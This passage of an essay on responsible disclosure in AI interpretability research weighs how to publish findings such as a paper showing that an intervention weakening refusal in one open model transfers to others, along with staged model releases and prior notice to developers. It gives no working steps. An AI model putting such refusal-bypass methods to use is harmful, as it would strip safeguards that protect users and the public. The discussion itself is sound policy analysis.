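In their survey, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold them when warranted. They advise anyone who finds a failure in a deployed model to work with the developer to fix it before publishing. They also advise developers to combine different kinds of safeguard and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work. If a system passes such a test, publishing a description of its safeguards should do little damage. They don't treat dual use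 as a reason to restrict interpretability research, because openness allows other researchers to replicate findings and discover failures. They leave researchers to judge when withholding is warranted, and two careful researchers could reach different decisions about the same result.

Cristofano (2026) reports in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* that an intervention that weakens refusal in one open model can carry over to others. He acknowledges in the impact statement that people could use the method to bypass safeguards. He released the code and the harmless data but withheld the harmful prompts. He describes the method as a diagnostic instrument and argues that a transparent understanding of refusal is better in the long run than "security by obscurity".

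These precautions probably reduce the risk very little. The paper describes the withheld prompts as a standard kind, and calling the code a diagnostic instrument doesn't limit what people can do with it. The argument against obscurity is stronger, but it supports publishing an explanation of refusal more than publishing working code. The statement also doesn't compare the method with existing ones, which is necessary to estimate marginal risk, or mention notifying the developers of the affected models.

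Developers face a similar choice when they release weights, and some now release models in stages. Thinking Machines Lab proposes to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, starting if necessary with monitored access or access for vetted defenders. Before releasing its own open model, Inkling, it commissioned tests from four outside organisations and fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Tse and colleagues describe the staged release of GLM-5.3, in which security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the weights came last. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, co-wrote their framework, so both favourable accounts come from interested parties.

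Staged release lets interpretability researchers report weaknesses before a model is public. If a researcher with early access finds that refusal depends on one fragile component, the developer can retrain the model before anyone downloads it. A month after release, the developer could fix the problem only in the next version.

### Four choices for an author

Full publication makes sense when a finding is general, or when people can already do what it would enable. The account of MLPs and attention could include the data, controls and failed experiments, because other researchers need them to judge whether the explanation is correct. It should still state which existing methods the result was compared with, so that readers can check the estimate of the added risk.

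If a particular detail creates most of the risk, a researcher can publish the main result now and the detail later. The delay is useful only if somebody uses the time, for example to replace a monitor or finish a safer model. It may also fail because another team publishes the same detail first. If the chance of that is 15% each month, the chance that the detail stays secret for six months is only about 38%. Announcing in advance when the detail will appear lets other researchers plan their checks and prevents a temporary delay from becoming permanent.

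Giving developers prior notice works best when they control the system. A company that hosts a model can change its filters or monitor within days, but the developer of an open model can't change the copies that other people run, so researchers should also notify the main hosting companies. Developers may also ignore the notice. Mindgard told CBS News that Moonshot had not answered its notice about Kimi 2.6. If researchers set a publication date when they give notice, a developer can't delay publication indefinitely by not replying.

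She can also describe the experiments and results publicly but give the full code only to researchers who want to replicate them. Her work would then get less independent scrutiny, particularly from people without connections in the field. As a compromise, she could release code that repeats her measurements on one small research model and leave out anything that produces a modified copy. A skilled programmer could write the missing part, so the restriction would mainly affect people who can only run finished software, and only until someone publishes a complete version.
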